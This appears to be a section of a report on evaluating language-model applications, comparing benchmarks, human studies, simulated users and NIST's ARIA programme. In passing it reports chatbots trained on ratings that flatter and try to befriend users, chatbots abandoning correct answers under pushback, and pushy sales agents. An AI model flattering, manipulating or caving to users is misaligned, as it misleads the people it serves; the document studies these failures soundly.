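Liao and Xiao compare evaluation methods by how realistic they are and the resources they require, and they don't expect everyone to use the most realistic one. For example, a clinic that wants to buy speech recognition software can look up error rates in an hour. Having its doctors check transcripts of real appointments might take weeks, and finding out whether the software changes patients' treatment could take a year.

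### Two kinds of realism

Context realism is how closely a test resembles the situation in which people will use the technology. Realism of human requirements is how closely the test's measure matches what those people need. A test can have one without the other. For example, a benchmark that uses real office emails but scores summaries by word overlap has a fairly realistic setting, but word overlap is a poor match for what users need from a summary.

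The table applies the main methods to Liao and Xiao's example of an app that summarises earlier messages.

| Method | What evaluators do | Context realism | Requirement realism | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Compare summaries of news stories with reference texts | Low | Low | Computing |
| Benchmark tied to a use | Score summaries of workplace threads on several measures | Medium | Low to medium | Collecting and labelling threads |
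| Human rating | Ask raters whether a summary is clear and accurate | Low | Medium | Raters' pay and training |
| Rating tied to a use | Give raters a reply to write, then ask about the summary | Medium | Medium to high | Longer rating sessions |
| Expert walkthrough | Have a designer use the app as a busy employee would | Medium | Medium | Days of an expert's time |
| Simulated user | Have a language model read the summary and reply | Varies | Varies | Computing, plus human data to check it |
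| Lab study | Watch people answer prepared messages | Fairly high | High | Recruitment, pay, researchers' time |
| Field study | Follow people answering their own messages | Highest | Highest | Months of work, privacy safeguards |
| Monitoring after release | Analyse usage and complaints | Highest | Depends on what the company records | Harm to users before anyone notices a problem |

Liao and Xiao call their map coarse, and its placement of several methods is debatable. They discuss HELM, a collection of benchmarks that labels each test by task, domain and language, such as summarising news in English. HELM also reports six measures besides accuracy, including robustness and bias. Liao and Xiao welcome the labels because a buyer can see what a score refers to. However, the categories come from tasks NLP researchers already studied rather than from a survey of what people do with language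 models.

More realism isn't always better. In a field study, participants' work varies (each has a different inbox, for example), so it takes more data to detect the same effect. A result from a law firm also may not hold in a school.

### From a field study to a cheap metric

Liao and Xiao recommend working "from the downstream up": studying real use first, then designing cheaper tests whose results match what those studies find. Their three requirements for the message app are coverage, ease of understanding and actionability, meaning that it helps the user decide what to write. The details and numbers below are invented to illustrate how this could work.

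Researchers start by interviewing 20 people who deal with long threads. Several complain about missing a request buried in an earlier message, others about not knowing what the sender expects of them. The researchers turn each requirement into something they can measure:

- Coverage means that the summary mentions every unanswered question and deadline.
- Ease means that the user can say who wants what after reading it once.
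- Actionability means that the user can write the reply without reopening the thread.

In the field study, 300 volunteers use the app on their own messages for six weeks. For each long thread, the app picks one of three summarisers at random. A reply counts as successful if the user sends it without reopening the thread and doesn't have to correct it the next day. Each summariser handles 1,000 threads. (A further set of threads without summaries would show whether the app saves any time at all.)

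The researchers then build two cheaper tests. In one, raters write a reply from the summary and say whether they had enough information. In the other, a language model lists the open questions in a thread and calculates the share the summary covers. The last column gives a conventional word-overlap score for comparison.

| Summariser | Successful replies in the field | Raters able to reply | Open questions covered | Word overlap |
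|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 78% | 88% | 0.31 |
| B | 64% | 70% | 79% | 0.38 |
| C | 51% | 66% | 70% | 0.35 |

Word overlap ranks the best summariser last. The two new tests produce the same order as the field study, but this is weak evidence, because a test that ranked three summarisers at random would get the order right one time in six. Checking the metric on individual threads is more informative. If users succeed 75% of the time when the summary covers every open question and 40% when it misses one, the metric measures something that matters to them. The researchers should calculate those figures from threads they didn't use to design the metric, and separately for groups such as people writing in a second language.

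The team could now test a new version in minutes, send promising versions to raters, and save field studies for major changes. But the metric measures only coverage. Training the summariser to score well on it may produce summaries that list 20 questions and are exhausting to read. The team therefore needs a separate measure of how easy the summaries are to read, and should repeat the field study from time to time to check whether the quicker tests still give matching results.

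### Training a simulated user

A language model that plays the user could test an app at any hour for the price of the computing. In ChatBench, Chang and colleagues built such a simulated user from GPT-4o. It received an exam question and wrote the first message to the chatbot. After each reply, it either submitted an answer or wrote another message. They trained it on real conversations about 237 questions, using each user message and each final answer as a separate training example, and tested it on the other 159 questions.

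The table shows how well three methods predicted real users' accuracy on each test question. The columns show which chatbot people were using.

| Correlation with real users' accuracy | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, free-text answers | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Training raised the correlations by 0.22 and 0.26. Before training, the simulated user was a worse predictor than giving the chatbot the whole question, because it made too few of the mistakes people make. After training, it was clearly better for GPT-4o, but for Llama its lead was only 0.04 on 124 questions, which could easily be chance.

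The test questions also came from the same five subjects as the training questions, and the conversations involved the same two chatbots. A company using this simulator on a new model or different task would need to check it again.

### Where simulated and real users differ

Most teams use simulated users without such training. A common example is the benchmark τ-bench, in which an AI agent serves airline and shop customers played by a language model. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who tended to stay polite and supply all their details at once. People's messages were short 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o playing the customer.

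More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating customers. Zhou and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave. Some of its behaviour became more lifelike, but its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

A simulator can also give roughly the right average success rate but the wrong rates for particular groups of tasks. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 τ-bench tasks on which an agent's success rate averaged 50% with a simulated customer. With people in the United States, it averaged 45%. But the agent succeeded 31% of the time with people on tasks where it had failed all five simulated attempts, and only 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Chance explains part of the gap on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, since an agent that can do a task 20%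 of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵).

The simulator's success rates were less accurate for speakers of African American English, off by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 12 for speakers of Standard American English. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American English, at 39% compared with 51%. Switching simulators changed the same agent's success rate by up to 9 points.

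The people in both studies were playing a part, so they couldn't decide that they no longer wanted the flight. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a purchase. Chen gave a simulator each conversation up to a certain point and compared its next message with the customer's real one. Customers who didn't buy showed resistance in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% of the simulator's. Messages that weighed up the purchase made up 40.1% of the simulator's and 21.9% of the real customers'.

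Chen puts most weight on the finding that the simulator exaggerated interest more for people who didn't buy than for those who did. Some of that difference is unavoidable. Customers know their own doubts, while a simulator has only the conversation to go on, so even a perfect one would show too much interest for future non-buyers and too little for future buyers. Those errors would cancel out overall, but in Chen's data the simulator exaggerated interest for both groups, by 0.40 points for non-buyers and 0.09 for buyers on a scale from 0 to 4. Anyone testing a pushy sales agent on it would probably overestimate how well pushing works.

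Simulated users can also push back for different reasons than real users do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined real ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot had either challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. Users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It mostly objected when it judged the chatbot to be wrong, and sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. In a test for sycophancy, such a simulator would put little pressure on a chatbot that was right, so the test could miss chatbots that abandon correct answers when users object.

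Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 were more sensitive to being challenged, as people are, but they objected far too often. Sonnet did so after half of all challenges. A language model labelled these messages, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the differences between simulators are large enough that each one needs its own check.

Simulated users do better at ranking systems that differ clearly. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries compared four chatbots, and GPT-4o played each participant based on their profile. The simulated participants ranked the chatbots in broadly the same order as the real ones, but they predicted individual preferences poorly and talked about different subjects from the people they simulated. A developer could use them to discard a weak model, but not to find out what an individual or a small group wants.

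*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes a framework for checking a simulator by comparing simulated and real users on eight points: their goals, feedback, emotions, personal details, knowledge, message length, wording and mistakes. For a tutoring product, knowledge probably matters most, because a simulated pupil who already understands fractions can't show whether an explanation of them works.

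### Cost and speed

Studies with people can cost less than one might expect. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, which comes to about £5,500 for all 530. Specialists cost much more. The programmers' pay in METR's first trial comes to about $74,000. Neither figure includes researchers' salaries. These sums are a serious obstacle for a university group, but small for a company with millions of users.

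A cheap test can reduce the amount of human data a team needs, by an amount that depends on how well it predicts human results. Suppose the team wants to estimate average success with people and can run the cheap test on as many tasks as it likes. If the two sets of results have a correlation of r across tasks, then approximately:

human-tested tasks needed with the cheap test = (1 − r²) × tasks needed without it

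For the trained ChatBench simulator with GPT-4o, r is 0.63, so a team would need about 40% fewer human-tested tasks. For the untrained version, r is 0.41, and the team would need only 17% fewer. Either way, the team needs some human results to measure r and correct the simulator's bias. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers compare agents broadly with simulators, have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and report whether the ranking stays the same.

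Speed is a harder problem, because a company may replace a model before a field study of it ends. A team can shorten the next study by keeping its tasks, questionnaires and volunteers ready. Some findings, such as ChatBench's evidence that people leave out facts, may also apply to later models.

### Reproducibility and research ethics

Human studies can be harder to reproduce than benchmarks because different groups of people may behave differently. Zhou and colleagues measured this by repeating their study with three separate groups. On their similarity index, the groups scored 92.7 out of 100 against one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0. So a human study can be fairly reproducible if enough people take part.

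Automated studies are less repeatable than they look. Huang could not fix the exact version of the models behind the simulators, and two batches from the same simulator gave different estimates. In both kinds of study, researchers can make results easier to trust by stating their plans in advance, as Chang and colleagues did for their main comparisons. Under *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for AI evaluations, evaluators define success and the uncertainty of their estimates while planning, then justify their choice of method.

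Studies with people also raise ethical problems that a benchmark mostly avoids. Chang and colleagues list fair pay, informed consent and the removal of personal information. For the message app, a volunteer can consent to sharing their own emails but not a colleague's. The researchers could record only whether the volunteer reopened the thread, and ask everyone in a conversation for consent before showing it to raters.

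Sometimes a simulated user is the more ethical choice. Nobody should give a suicidal person a chatbot that might encourage suicide just to see what happens. But leaving people out of a study doesn't protect them if the company releases the product anyway. They will still face the risk, without having agreed to a study and perhaps without anyone checking on them.

### When a cheap test is enough

Evaluation mistakes do little harm early in development. If a team uses a benchmark to discard 15 of 20 versions of a summariser, it may lose the best one, but no user is harmed. Liao and Xiao also accept evaluation that needs few resources for a first academic paper on a new algorithm, but they consider it irresponsible for an organisation to rely on such tests alone when it makes a model widely available.

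The choice of method also depends on the task. According to ExecutiveGov, draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes automated benchmarks as most suitable for stable, structured tasks with verifiable answers. They work less well where quality is subjective, conditions change or a person takes part. By that standard, a benchmark could be enough for software that copies invoice numbers into a database, but not for the message app.

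Even a good human study before a wide release can miss rare failures, as Google's study of 98 patients could have. After 1,000 conversations without a serious failure, the true rate could still plausibly be 3 in 1,000, which would mean 3,000 serious failures a day across a million daily conversations. Monitoring after release can find failures that are too rare for any affordable study, and a company can limit the damage they do by releasing the product to a small share of users first and keeping the old version ready.

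### Scoring people and models together

In 2025, Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed centaur evaluations, which score people and models working together. They argue that testing models alone steers developers towards replacing people, while joint tests would reward systems that help people do better work.

A joint score, which measures how well people do with a model's help, doesn't show how much the person and the model each contribute. If a model gets 95% of questions right and users copy its answers, the joint score is also 95%. A model that scores 80% alone but helps people reach 90% would rank lower, even though its users contribute more. To see what each side adds, an evaluator also needs scores for the person alone and the model alone, as in ChatBench, and has to assign similar people to each model.

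Such a ranking would be expensive but possible. When people get about 70% of answers right, comparing two models to within 2 percentage points takes about 4,000 answers per model. If each person gives nine answers, as in ChatBench, each model needs about 450 people and $2,600 in pay. Testing all 427 models in Chatbot Arena's text ranking this way would cost about $1.1 million, and more if the tasks required lawyers or doctors. A buyer choosing between three models could do it for under $8,000.

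### Who has adopted these methods

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme combines three levels of testing, described in its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024). Model testing uses fixed prompts to confirm what an application can do. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they normally would.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that covered seven applications from five organisations. Testers used the applications to ask about a television series without wanting spoilers, or to plan a meal or a trip. Spoilers served as a harmless stand-in for private or dangerous information. Annotators labelled 508 conversations, and field testers answered questions such as how likely they were to cook the recommended meal.

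NIST (2025) gives example scores from 0 to 10 for three applications, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application won't do its job properly.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

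NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task. Even for the same application, results differed between levels. With fixed prompts, A looked safer than it did when people used it, while C looked much riskier. In all three examples, the overall score equals the highest of the three levels' scores, so a good result at one level doesn't offset a bad one at another.

C's high score may point to real problems or may result from the choice of prompts. The meal-planning test had only eight prompts, including one that asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", which few people would request. But field testers saw less risk in C than the annotators did (2.03 compared with 3.56), so they may have missed real problems. The pilot is better evidence that results can differ between levels than of how safe these products were.

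ARIA was still active in 2026. NIST lists a manual dated 18 September for planning ARIA-style evaluations. NIST's August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), recognises that requirements and methods vary between applications. Companies don't have to pass any of these tests, and GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* points out that ARIA is not a certification programme.

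Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute helped run PRISM-X. Participants preferred the chatbots that Kirk and colleagues had trained on people's ratings, but the training had also made them more likely to flatter users and try to befriend them. Two of the same researchers worked on the month-long trial of warmer and colder chatbots, which could measure attachment as well as first impressions.

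AI companies have run studies with people too. OpenAI took part in the four-week trial on loneliness, Google tested its medical chatbot with clinic patients, and researchers at Microsoft helped create ChatBench. These were research projects on particular systems, and they don't commit the companies to testing their next models the same way.
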